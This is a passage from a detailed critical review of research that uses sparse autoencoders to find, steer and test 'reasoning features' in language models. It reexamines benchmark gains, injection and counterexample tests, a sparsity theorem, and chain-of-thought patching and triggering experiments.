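| 3942 | +3.3 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395 | +3.3 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.3 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691 | +3.3 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
| 61104 | +13.3 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

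Galichin and colleagues write that seven of the ten features brought consistent improvements, but the table shows only six, because feature 3942 lowered two of the three scores. In the abstract, they report a 2.2% gain in performance and traces that are 20.5% longer, but these MATH-500 figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points and lengthened the traces by about 5%, while feature 16778 raised the score by 0.8 points and lengthened the traces by 20.5%.

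The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, is an increase from 16 correct problems to 20. If steering changed the result on only those four problems, and each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, all four would be improvements one time in 16. Galichin and colleagues tried ten features, so this gain could be due to chance. The gains on MATH-500 are also hard to interpret, because the researchers had already chosen nine of the ten features for doing well on it, and some of those will have done well the first time by chance.

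AIME and GPQA Diamond played no part in that choice, and six features improved on both. These results are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because they all use the same unsteered result, and an unlucky unsteered run would make every feature look helpful. Paper Reviews by AI (2025), a website of machine-written summaries, reproduces the results table from the March 2025 version, which covered four other features and scored single attempts. In that table, the unsteered model scored 54.0% on GPQA Diamond, as high as the best steered result in the later version, and three of the four features lowered that score. All four raised the AIME score, from 46.6% to between 50.0% and 60.0%, so AIME gains appeared in both versions.

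The benchmark table has no results for random directions. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing components to amplify and included a random control. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, amplifying random neurons raised the AIME score from 10.0% to 16.7%, while amplifying features chosen by ReasonScore raised it to 13.3%. Over two models and four benchmarks, the ReasonScore features beat random neurons in five of eight comparisons, by at most 3.3 points, which is one AIME problem. Neither model was trained to write long reasoning traces, so these results may understate how well ReasonScore works on the kind of model it was designed for. They still show that an AIME gain of a few problems is weak evidence without a random control.

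### Longer traces and higher scores

Five of the six features that improved all three scores also made the traces longer on all three benchmarks. A model that writes a longer trace may correct mistakes or finish a calculation regardless of why it kept going, so the extra length could explain some of the gains.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tested how often longer reasoning corrects wrong answers in the same distilled model. They collected 495 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, added "wait" at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. Without any steering, this corrected 21% of them. It corrected 6% of wrong answers on GPQA and 1% on the 2025 AIME. Because the test included only wrong answers, these rates don't account for any right answers that longer reasoning would have made wrong.

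When models choose how much to write, their longer answers tend to be less accurate. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% in the third and fourth groups to 44.4% in the longest. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model it fell from 91.1% to 24.4%, though for Qwen3-30B-Thinking it hardly fell. Part of this pattern, but not all of it, arises because hard problems lead to long traces. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared traces for the same question across ten reasoning models and found that shorter traces, and those that reviewed earlier steps less, were more often correct. *Concise-9B* (2026), a study of unproductive thinking in Qwen3.5-9B, examined 387 pairs of traces in which one solved a problem and the other failed, and the shorter trace was correct in 60% of them.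 Yet the same model scored higher with a larger token budget, because more of its long traces could finish.

These findings are compatible because a model writes more when it does badly on a problem, but cutting it off would make its results worse. They also mean that no one can predict accuracy from the length of a steered trace. A better comparison would make the unsteered model continue until its traces were as long as the steered ones, then check whether steering still had an advantage.

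Feature 61104 is the best evidence that longer traces alone don't explain the gains. It had the largest gain on AIME and improved the other two scores, while shortening the traces by 3% to 8%. Galichin and colleagues interpret it as a feature for uncertainty, but the benchmark scores cannot show whether it improved the model's inferences, made the model less likely to abandon a good approach, or scored higher by chance.

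### Comparing the base model with the reasoning model

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features appear only after a model has learned to write long chains of thought. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and ordinary text. They then trained the SAE further after switching the model, the text or both, and looked for the original features at each stage. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) with some feature in the new SAE.

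| Model and text used for the SAE | Of the 200 candidates | Of the 46 features |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning model and traces, switching the text first | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning model and traces, switching the model first | 73% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that most of the features emerge only after training for reasoning. The base model's score of 0% on ordinary text is weak evidence for this, because the reasoning model, which the features came from, also scored 0% there. An SAE learns features for the text it is trained on, and ordinary text rarely shows someone hesitating over a calculation.

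On reasoning traces, the SAE recovered about two of the 46 features from the base model, compared with more than half from the reasoning model. The presence of reasoning text alone cannot account for this large difference. Even in the last two rows, which use the model in which the features were found and the same kind of text, the SAE failed to recover 40% to 49% of the features.

Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce both false negatives and false positives. They took the 0.7 threshold from earlier work, and it could miss a feature whose direction rotated during training. A direction that turned by 50 degrees but kept its function would have a similarity of 0.64 and count as absent. They suggest that the recovery rate was low because they adapted an existing SAE at each stage, using 30% of the tokens needed to train one from scratch. The results support the claim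 that the directions an SAE finds change during training, but they don't show whether the base model already holds the same information in another form. Researchers can test that by intervening on the base model.

### Selecting features by their effects

Fang and colleagues chose features by their effect on the output, not by their activity near a word. For each of five strategies, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method, they listed a few keywords. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that converts activations into word scores, and kept the feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords. This left 143 features in the distilled Llama model. They then steered with each one on 50 problems and ranked the features by how often GPT-4o judged that the strategy had become more frequent.

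Of the features that passed the keyword step, 61% could control a strategy, compared with 33% of an equal number chosen by ReasonScore. Steering did more than make the model repeat the keywords. On AIME problems, it succeeded in 76% of cases, averaged over two models, while directly raising the keywords' scores succeeded in 41%. In the experiment on wrong MATH-500 answers, steering raised the correction rate from 21% to 33%, although a separate network, trained on which features had corrected earlier mistakes, chose the feature to steer for each problem.

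However, the main experiments steered at the last layer, so no later layer could use the feature to make an inference. Apart from a final rescaling, adding the feature's direction there raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount. The reasoning may well improve because the new words become part of the model's input, but the feature itself has acted as a broad preference for certain words. In Qwen3-8B, features from layers beyond 20 worked about as well, so the effect isn't confined to the last layer. Fang and colleagues also subtracted a feature for checking by another method. The distilled Llama model then checked its work 9 times per answer instead of 13, its traces shrank by 14%, and its AIME accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem.

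Li and colleagues avoided word lists and selected components by their contribution to a correct final answer. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, borrows the weights that reinforcement learning gives to better and worse attempts, but uses them to score the model's components instead of changing the model. In simplified form, a component's score is

score = Σ (activation × average slope × weight of the attempt)

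with the sum running over all the tokens the model writes. The slope is how much a small increase in the component would raise the log probability of the token the model chose, averaged as the component goes from zero to its actual value. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.1 on some token. In a correct attempt with a weight of +1.73, that token adds 0.35 to the score. In a wrong attempt with a weight of −0.58, it subtracts 0.12. A feature scores highly if it promotes the tokens of successful attempts more than those of failures.

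Removing the top features cut Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random ones cut it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a slightly smaller drop than removing random features caused. This is better evidence that the features are necessary than ReasonScore's steering results, because the effect is large, was compared with a control and is mostly confined to mathematics. However, most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so removing them at random may remove very little. A fairer control would remove random features that are about as active as the top ones.

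Some of the selected features also seem tied to particular phrases. One is most active on "Therefore", another on "the answer" and a third on "first step", though a fourth is active during explicit calculations such as 0.25 × 80. Selecting features by outcome can still pick out features for stock phrases if the model needs those phrases to set out a solution. The fall to 28.8% could mean that the model lost the ability to make certain inferences, or that it could no longer organise its written work well enough to reach an answer.

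## Testing whether features follow the words or the reasoning

Amplifying a feature can raise benchmark scores, and removing it can lower them, even if the feature responds mainly to stock phrases. Ma and colleagues tested this possibility in a study that also circulated as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They chose the features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text and checked whether inserting a few words was enough to activate them. They then had a language model write counterexamples for the features that the words had not activated. None of the features that went through both stages met the three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature.

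### Inserting words into ordinary text

The reasoning text came from s1K and General Inquiry. s1K has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini, and General Inquiry has about 6,000 questions on subjects from science to everyday decisions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books and academic papers. For each comparison, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of each kind, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. The average d of the selected features ranged from roughly 0.6 to 1.0, depending on the model and the text.

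They then listed the single tokens, pairs and triples that activated each feature most, and inserted some of them into ordinary passages in eight ways. The simplest put three of the top tokens at the start. For a feature most active on "wait", "let" and "so", a passage might begin "wait let so The museum opened in 1954". Other methods scattered the tokens through the passage, replaced random words with them, or inserted two pairs or one triple. For each method, the researchers compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones.

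They measured the change with Cohen's d again and classified each feature by whichever method had the largest effect. The table shows the share of candidates in each class for some of the models.

| Model and reasoning text | Token-driven (d at least 0.8) | Partially (0.5 to 0.8) | Weakly (0.2 to 0.5) | Context-dependent (below 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, s1K | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
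| Llama-3.1-8B, s1K | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, General Inquiry | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, s1K | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B, General Inquiry | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B, s1K | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B, General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens across 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer, reasoning text and ranking method), but the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%. The abstract's range covers only the 14 main configurations, which used two Gemma-3 models and the distilled Llama model. Of the other eight, six used the other three models in the table and two replaced Cohen's d with a different ranking method. In the first version of the study, from January 2026, the range was 59% to 94% across 20 configurations.

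These percentages count small effects as well as large ones. In Gemma-2-2B, 56% of the candidates from s1K responded to the tokens, but only 2% responded strongly. With 500 passages on each side, random variation would produce a d of 0.2 in the expected direction less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so chance explains few of these responses, even after taking the best of eight methods. A bigger problem is that none of the eight methods inserts random tokens, so some of the weaker effects could come from disrupting a passage with any out-of-place words.

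The stronger effects are harder to explain that way, and some brought activity close to its level on reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, using the best method for each feature raised the candidates' average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, which is 94% of the way to the 558.3 measured on reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, only 36% of the way to the 144.2 measured on reasoning text. Inserted words could therefore produce very high activations, but they did not reproduce the whole pattern of activity found on reasoning text.

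### Counterexamples written by a language model

A feature that isn't activated by three inserted tokens may still respond to a longer phrase. To test this, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and showed Gemini 3 Pro examples of the text that most activated each one. Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what activated the feature, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives are texts without reasoning that strongly activate the feature, and false negatives are paraphrases of reasoning passages that keep the meaning but leave the feature almost inactive.

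The researchers ran every counterexample through the model they were studying. A false positive had to activate the feature above 50% of its highest activation on reasoning text, and a false negative had to keep it below 5%. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round and could revise its hypothesis between rounds. The search stopped after three valid examples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature or a confound, something that merely accompanies reasoning.

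Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B is a clear case of a feature that follows the words. It was highly active on a solution to a problem in which Olivia has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. Gemini's hypothesis was that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and is active on the word "I". One false positive begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on to describe crumbs from dinner, and the feature was about as active on it as on the marble solution. The corresponding false negative begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and still adds 2 to get 9, but the feature was almost inactive. "First, I need to" is longer than anything the injection test inserted, which is probably why that test classified the feature as context-dependent.

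Gemini judged all 248 features from the main configurations to be confounds. It reached the same verdict on 117 more features from the three additional models, with high confidence for 100 of them. Among the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report search length, 75% needed at most two rounds to find counterexamples, so most of these verdicts didn't depend on a long search for unusual sentences.

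### Why sparsity can favour cues

The argument about sparsity sketched earlier gives a mathematical reason to expect such results. Ma and colleagues model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a · v₁ + b · g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that all reasoning traces share, and a is its strength. The term b · g represents everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. The vector g is random, with a variance of 1/n in each of n other directions, so the average squared length of b · g is b² for any n.

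Now suppose an SAE has exactly one feature for each direction. It represents the activation with the strengths z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the directions and λ is the sparsity penalty. The directions are at right angles, so the problem splits into a separate one for each. If the activation has size x along a direction, the best strength minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero when z = x − λ/2. If x is between zero and λ/2, the best strength is zero. Negative values work the same way. The penalty therefore takes λ/2 off the size of every strength and removes those that were smaller than that to begin with.

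Let the cue strength a and the spread component b both be 1, let the penalty λ be 0.5, and let there be 100 spread directions. The penalty takes 0.25 off each strength, so the cue keeps 0.75 of its size. A typical strength in each of the other directions is 1/√100 = 0.1. Only strengths at least 2.5 times as large as that survive, which happens in about one direction in 80. The theorem puts an upper limit on the energy that survives in the spread component, meaning the expected sum of its squared strengths:

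surviving energy ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In this example, u is 2.5 and φ(u) is about 0.0175, so at most about 2 × 0.0175 / 2.5 = 0.014, or 1.4%, of the energy remains.

With fewer directions, each one holds more of the energy and loses a smaller share of it. The last column of the table comes from an exact formula that Ma and colleagues derive before taking the limit.

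| Spread directions | u | Upper limit on surviving energy | Exact surviving energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 36 | 1.5 | 17% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

The cue keeps 56% (0.75²) of its energy in all three cases. The dictionary contains every direction the SAE needs, so the sparsity penalty alone causes this loss.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary's directions are at right angles. Real SAEs usually have many more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. The theorem also leaves out how training produces the dictionary. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

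Its most important assumption is that the reasoning is what varies between traces. If many traces contain the same kind of step, such as subtracting one quantity from another, their activations may share a direction for that step. An SAE could then preserve that direction just as it preserves a cue, because the mathematics implies that it tends to preserve whatever stays constant across traces. If models expressed the same inference in many different ways, the SAE could preserve a direction for the inference and lose the wording.

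A second version of the theorem, for Top-K SAEs, limits the surviving share of the spread component to K/n × (2 log(2n) + 2), which is about 17% with K = 10 and n = 1,000 directions. The effect depends on n being much larger than K. The SAE from the ReasonScore study uses about 85 features per token, and a Top-K SAE that kept that many could retain nearly all of a component spread over 100 directions if it had little else to represent. Real activations also contain the topic, the grammar and the format, which would take up some of the K features, so how much reasoning a Top-K SAE would lose has to be measured.

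### Objections to the test

The short passages limit the kinds of reasoning the study could find. R1 often writes more than a thousand tokens on a problem. Ma and colleagues say they truncated their inputs to 64 tokens, which suggests that they kept only the opening of each trace. There, a model usually restates the problem and describes how it will begin, and it has little to backtrack from yet. This may be one reason so many of the features followed phrases like "First, I need to".

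Scoring a passage by its highest activation also ignores how long a feature stays active. Suppose a feature fires briefly on the word "so" in ordinary text but stays active throughout a deduction in a reasoning trace. If the peak activation is the same in both, the two passages get the same score.

The selection rules tend to exclude features that are specific to one kind of reasoning step. Candidates needed a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. The AUC is the chance that a random reasoning passage scores higher than a random ordinary passage, with ties usually counting as half. For example, a perfect backtracking feature might be active in 10% of the reasoning passages and never in ordinary text. The reasoning passage would then score higher in 10% of comparisons and tie in the other 90%, for an AUC of only 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The study would have excluded this feature before testing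 it. A feature for a single kind of inference doesn't need to be active on all reasoning, so the candidate list probably includes too few of the most plausible features. The two reasoning collections also produced very different rankings. In Gemma-3-4B, their top-100 lists shared only 11 to 16 features, depending on the layer. Either the two kinds of reasoning use different features or the ranking mostly picked up differences in style.

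Some of the counterexamples depend on a narrow idea of reasoning. Feature 14872 in Gemma-3-4B was active on plans for solving arithmetic problems. One of its false positives begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and the speaker then plans to look up the recommended pressure and work out which tyre is low. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning, but a feature for practical planning ought to be active on it. Some of the paraphrases, on the other hand, lose the reasoning they were supposed to preserve. Feature 491 was active on a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, and its false negative states that the ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. It keeps the topic but drops the planning. The paraphrase for feature 4010 does keep every step of the calculation.

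A language model made the final judgement, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure depends on that model's abilities. They checked the activations by experiment and reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but deciding whether a paraphrase preserves the reasoning still takes judgement. SAE features are inactive on most text, so a paraphrase that drifts in meaning can easily produce a false negative. The finding of zero genuine features would be more informative alongside results for features whose meaning is undisputed, such as one for Python code. If the procedure rejected many of those too, it would be too strict.

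Even a perfect version of the test would leave open the two possibilities that Ma and colleagues allow for. One is that a feature responds to both a cue and some aspect of the reasoning. Such a feature would fail the test because the cue alone would produce false positives. The other is that reasoning is spread over many features, which a study that tests them one at a time could not detect.

The results also don't apply directly to the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues interpreted as reasoning features. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE, but they ranked its features by how well they separated short passages of reasoning from ordinary text, whereas ReasonScore uses activity near ten chosen words. The two lists may overlap, but the study did not test the 46 features as a group. It does give good reason to expect many of them to fail its tests, since they were selected based on words.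 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats the two sets of findings as compatible, because features associated with reasoning can change a model's traces or strategies even if tests with inserted cues and paraphrases challenge the claim that they represent abstract reasoning.

### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B. They took the three features with the highest d on s1K and amplified each one at layer 22 with a steering strength of 2.

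| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Amplifying feature 1053 reduced the number of correct answers on GPQA Diamond from about 75 of 198 to 27, and amplifying feature 0 reduced the number of correct AIME answers from 8 to 3. Only feature 578 had an effect that could be called small. These results contradict the abstract, which describes the outcome as "minimal changes", and a summary for general readers in which Ma and colleagues write that changing such features has little effect on benchmark performance.

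The large losses still don't show that these features carry reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, which might happen after any strong enough disturbance. The experiment didn't include steering along random directions for comparison, and Ma and colleagues don't base their conclusions on it.

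### Replications and replies

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) repeated the injection test on the distilled Llama model with the ReasonScore SAE and reproduced the original classification almost exactly. It classified 46 features as token-driven, 12 as partially token-driven, 21 as weakly token-driven and 21 as context-dependent, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 in the original. One effect size from the ranking stage did not match the published value.

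They also measured how much of the preceding text each feature depends on, without using word lists or a language model as judge. For every earlier token, they calculated how sensitive the feature's activation was to a small change in that token's starting vector. They squared these sensitivities, scaled them to add up to 1, and took the entropy of the result. A feature that depends on a single token scores 0 bits, and one that depends equally on 16 tokens scores 4 bits.

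In the ReasonScore SAE, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits, equivalent to about 21 equally influential tokens, and context-dependent features averaged 4.68 bits, equivalent to about 26. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature scores higher than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73% of the time. At three earlier layers, with different SAEs, the figure was 77% to 84%. The injection test therefore measures a real difference of degree between the two classes. Even the token-driven features usually depend on more than the few words that can activate them.

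Lin and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail paraphrase test with a graded one and added a control. They compared each feature's activation on the original passage, a paraphrase, the same tokens in shuffled order, and unrelated text. Suppose the four activations are 10, 6, 4 and 2. The paraphrase retains (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50%, of the activation above the unrelated text, and the shuffled version retains 25%. The difference of 25 percentage points is evidence that the feature responds to meaning as well as vocabulary. The typical score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. So a feature can lose much of its activation under paraphrase and still respond partly to meaning, which the original thresholds would not reveal.

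Their steering experiment includes a control that the ReasonScore study lacked. The distilled Llama model solved 86.5% of MATH-500 problems without steering, averaged over four attempts. Amplifying one feature chosen by ReasonScore raised this to 90.4%. Amplifying a random fifth of all the SAE's features raised it to 90.1%, and amplifying the fifth that depended on the most context raised it to 91.1%. Although the first intervention strongly amplifies one feature and the others gently amplify thousands, a gain of about four points on this benchmark does not require features related to reasoning. In two other models, amplifying the features that depended on the most context lowered the scores.

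Other researchers have argued that SAEs work at the wrong scale for reasoning, because they encode one token at a time while an inference spans a clause or several sentences. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an SAE to represent whole reasoning steps. Simple probes on its features could predict whether a step was correct and whether it was logical. Token-level SAEs failed to capture even the length of a step. Information about correctness and logic is therefore available in the step-level features, though the model may not use it in that form.

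*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) responds most directly to the problem that Ma and colleagues identified. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of ordinary text. Two were token-level SAEs. Another, called Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and then encodes the average. In each SAE, the researchers looked for separate features for backtracking, planning, induction, causal explanation and conditional assumptions, so no single feature had to cover all reasoning.

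They fixed each feature and its detection threshold before the final tests. They then tested passages that contained the reasoning without the cues, and passages that contained only the cues. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" involves backtracking but doesn't use the word "wait", which appears in "Please wait by the entrance" with no backtracking. When the cues were removed, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The Mean-Chunk features also mostly did not respond to passages that contained only the cues.

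The token-level SAE result supports Ma and colleagues because it shows the same weakness in a different model with a different selection method. The Mean-Chunk result shows that at least some of the failure comes from the token-level SAEs. Qwen's activations contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the usual words, and encoding the activations differently recovers much of it. The Mean-Chunk feature still missed a third of the passages, so it isn't fully stable under rewording.

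*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) holds the words fixed and varies the reasoning. It compares the model's representations of the same tokens, mostly function words and connectives, in passages that involve different operations, such as recall and deduction. If the representations differ by operation, the tokens themselves are unlikely to be the cause, although the surrounding words could still contribute.

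These studies weaken the case that activations hold only cues, but they mostly concern how a model represents text it reads. Wang and colleagues tested their backtracking feature on passages in which a plan changes, and the feature might respond to such a change in a story without being used when the model revises its own work. Averaging over a passage also includes tokens from its end, which a model has not yet written when it starts to backtrack. The Mean-Chunk feature is a better reasoning detector than those Ma and colleagues rejected, but to show that it belongs to a reasoning mechanism, researchers would have to change it while the model is solving a problem and predict the conclusion the model then reaches.

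## The same question with and without a chain of thought

Comparing reasoning traces with web pages also picks up differences in subject, tone and layout. Researchers can remove some of these differences by asking a model the same question twice, once with written reasoning and once with a direct answer. If written reasoning uses features that direct answering doesn't, they should appear as differences between the two runs.

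### Moving feature values between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, used this comparison on two models from the Pythia family, one with 70 million parameters and one with 2.8 billion. The questions came from GSM8K. The chain-of-thought prompt began with three worked examples, while the plain prompt contained only the problem. For each problem, they encoded one activation from each run and mixed the two lists of feature strengths:

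h_patch = h_CoT for the features in a chosen set S, and h_plain for all other features

They decoded the mixed list into an activation, put it into the plain run and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, unpatched)

With natural logarithms, a change of +2.4 makes the answer about 11 times as likely.

The set S held the K features whose strengths differed most between the runs. A patch curve plots the change against K to show whether a few features produce most of the effect. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues drew a second curve for K randomly chosen features. The table gives the results for the features that differed most, as described in the appendix to the 2025 version of *How does Chain of Thought Think?*.

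| Model | Dictionary size, relative to the activation | Change with two features | Change with more features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 times | above +2.5 | falls to about +1.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 times | above +3.2 | settles at about +2.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 times | no gain | falls to about −8 |
| Pythia-70M | 8 times | below zero | lowest at about −3 |

In the larger model, random features often raised the answer's probability more than the selected ones did. In one example, "confidence" improves from 1.2 to 4.3, and these numbers are probably gains in log probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But the result also suggests that the selection doesn't explain the effect.

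### What the patches carried

The activations came from layer 2, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the patch could carry only the influence of the three worked examples. Chen and colleagues chose an early layer because earlier research had found SAE features easier to interpret there, but by layer 2 of 32 a model has done little of its computation. The examples also show that a number should come next, which would make every number more likely, including the correct one. The measurements do not include wrong numbers for comparison. Inputs were limited to 256 tokens, and three detailed solutions could use up most of that before the question began.

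A bigger problem is that the patching may have mixed unrelated features. Chen and colleagues trained one SAE on activations from the chain-of-thought prompts and another on activations from the plain prompts, so feature 7 might respond to amounts of money in the first dictionary and to question marks in the second. The patching rule replaces the strength of feature 7 in one run with its strength in the other, which makes sense only if both runs use the same dictionary. The paper describes no step for matching features between dictionaries. It refers to "the SAE encoder" when it explains the patching, so the researchers may have used one of the two SAEs for both runs, but they don't say which.

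The procedure also replaces the model's activation with the decoder's output. Because of the reconstruction error, the patched run would differ from the original even if no feature values had changed. This could explain much of the random baseline. A dictionary four times the size of Pythia-2.8B's activations has 10,240 features. If 100 of them were active in either run, a random draw of 20 would miss all 100 about 82% of the time, and the reconstruction error would then be the only change to the activation. The methods section describes drawing from the full dictionary, although the results section refers to random features "activated" by the chain-of-thought prompt. A run with the reconstruction and no patched features would show how much of the gain came from reconstruction.

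One result from the smaller model also makes the gains hard to attribute to reasoning. With the larger dictionary, copying the values of two features in the opposite direction, from the plain prompt (which has no worked examples) to the chain-of-thought prompt, raised the answer's log probability by about 3, as much as the main effect in Pythia-2.8B.

Chen and colleagues also report that chain-of-thought features are easier to interpret in the larger model. They had GPT-3.5 describe each feature and predict when it would be active, then scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The average was 0.056 for the chain-of-thought features and −0.013 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.056 is so low that the descriptions were almost useless for predicting activity.

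The experiment therefore shows that altering an early activation in Pythia-2.8B can make the correct answer more likely. It doesn't identify the features responsible for the reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that patching only the final token cannot trace effects through the reasoning process.

### Starting a chain without asking for one

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, asked whether steering with a feature could replace an instruction to reason. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for an answer without explanation. They recorded the SAE features at the first step of the response and kept those whose average activity differed most between the prompts. They then steered with each of these features on training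 questions and selected the ones that improved the results.

In the main experiment, they used the direct prompt and steered only at the first step of the response. To avoid the reconstruction problem, they added only the difference that steering made to the decoder's output:

new activation = h + (decoded steered features − decoded original features)

If no feature is steered, the bracketed term is zero and the activation does not change. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens per response in parentheses.

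| Model | Features steered | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
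| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

These gains are far too large to be chance, and much larger than those from amplifying features chosen by ReasonScore. The response lengths show that the gains came from written reasoning, which steering produced even when Qwen's prompt included a command that turns off thinking. The paper's later title, which refers to triggering a chain of thought, fits these results better than the January 2026 title, *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, which suggested that the models were reasoning in some other way.

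In Llama-3.1-8B, the first word alone may trigger the reasoning. On one GSM8K example, the most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16", while the most likely with steering was "Let". The later steps of the response were not steered, but a model that has begun with "Let" will probably continue with an explanation. Steering this feature a few steps later had almost no effect. The most useful control would be to make the model start with "Let" without steering it. He and colleagues don't report this test, although they cite 2024 research in which Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou elicited reasoning just by changing how a model chose its output tokens.

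To rule out a feature that tracks wording, He and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a fake chain of thought, telling it to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations. The feature was less active than with the direct prompt, whereas requests to "think carefully" or explain the answer did activate it. So the feature doesn't respond to step-by-step formatting in general. But the lower activity would also fit a feature that helps the model open with "Let", because a restatement that follows those instructions would more naturally open with "First".

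Strongly activating the feature is enough to start a chain of thought, but most chains appear to start without it. On 200 GSM8K questions, its highest activation in the first 20 steps averaged 0.10 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt. The standard deviation with the chain-of-thought prompt was 0.41, so the feature was probably at or near zero in most of those runs. The choice of prompt explained only about 2% of the variation in its activity. Among responses to the same prompt, its activity had no clear relationship with whether the answer was correct. He et al. interpret the feature as a signal for entering a reasoning mode rather than a measure of how well the model reasons.

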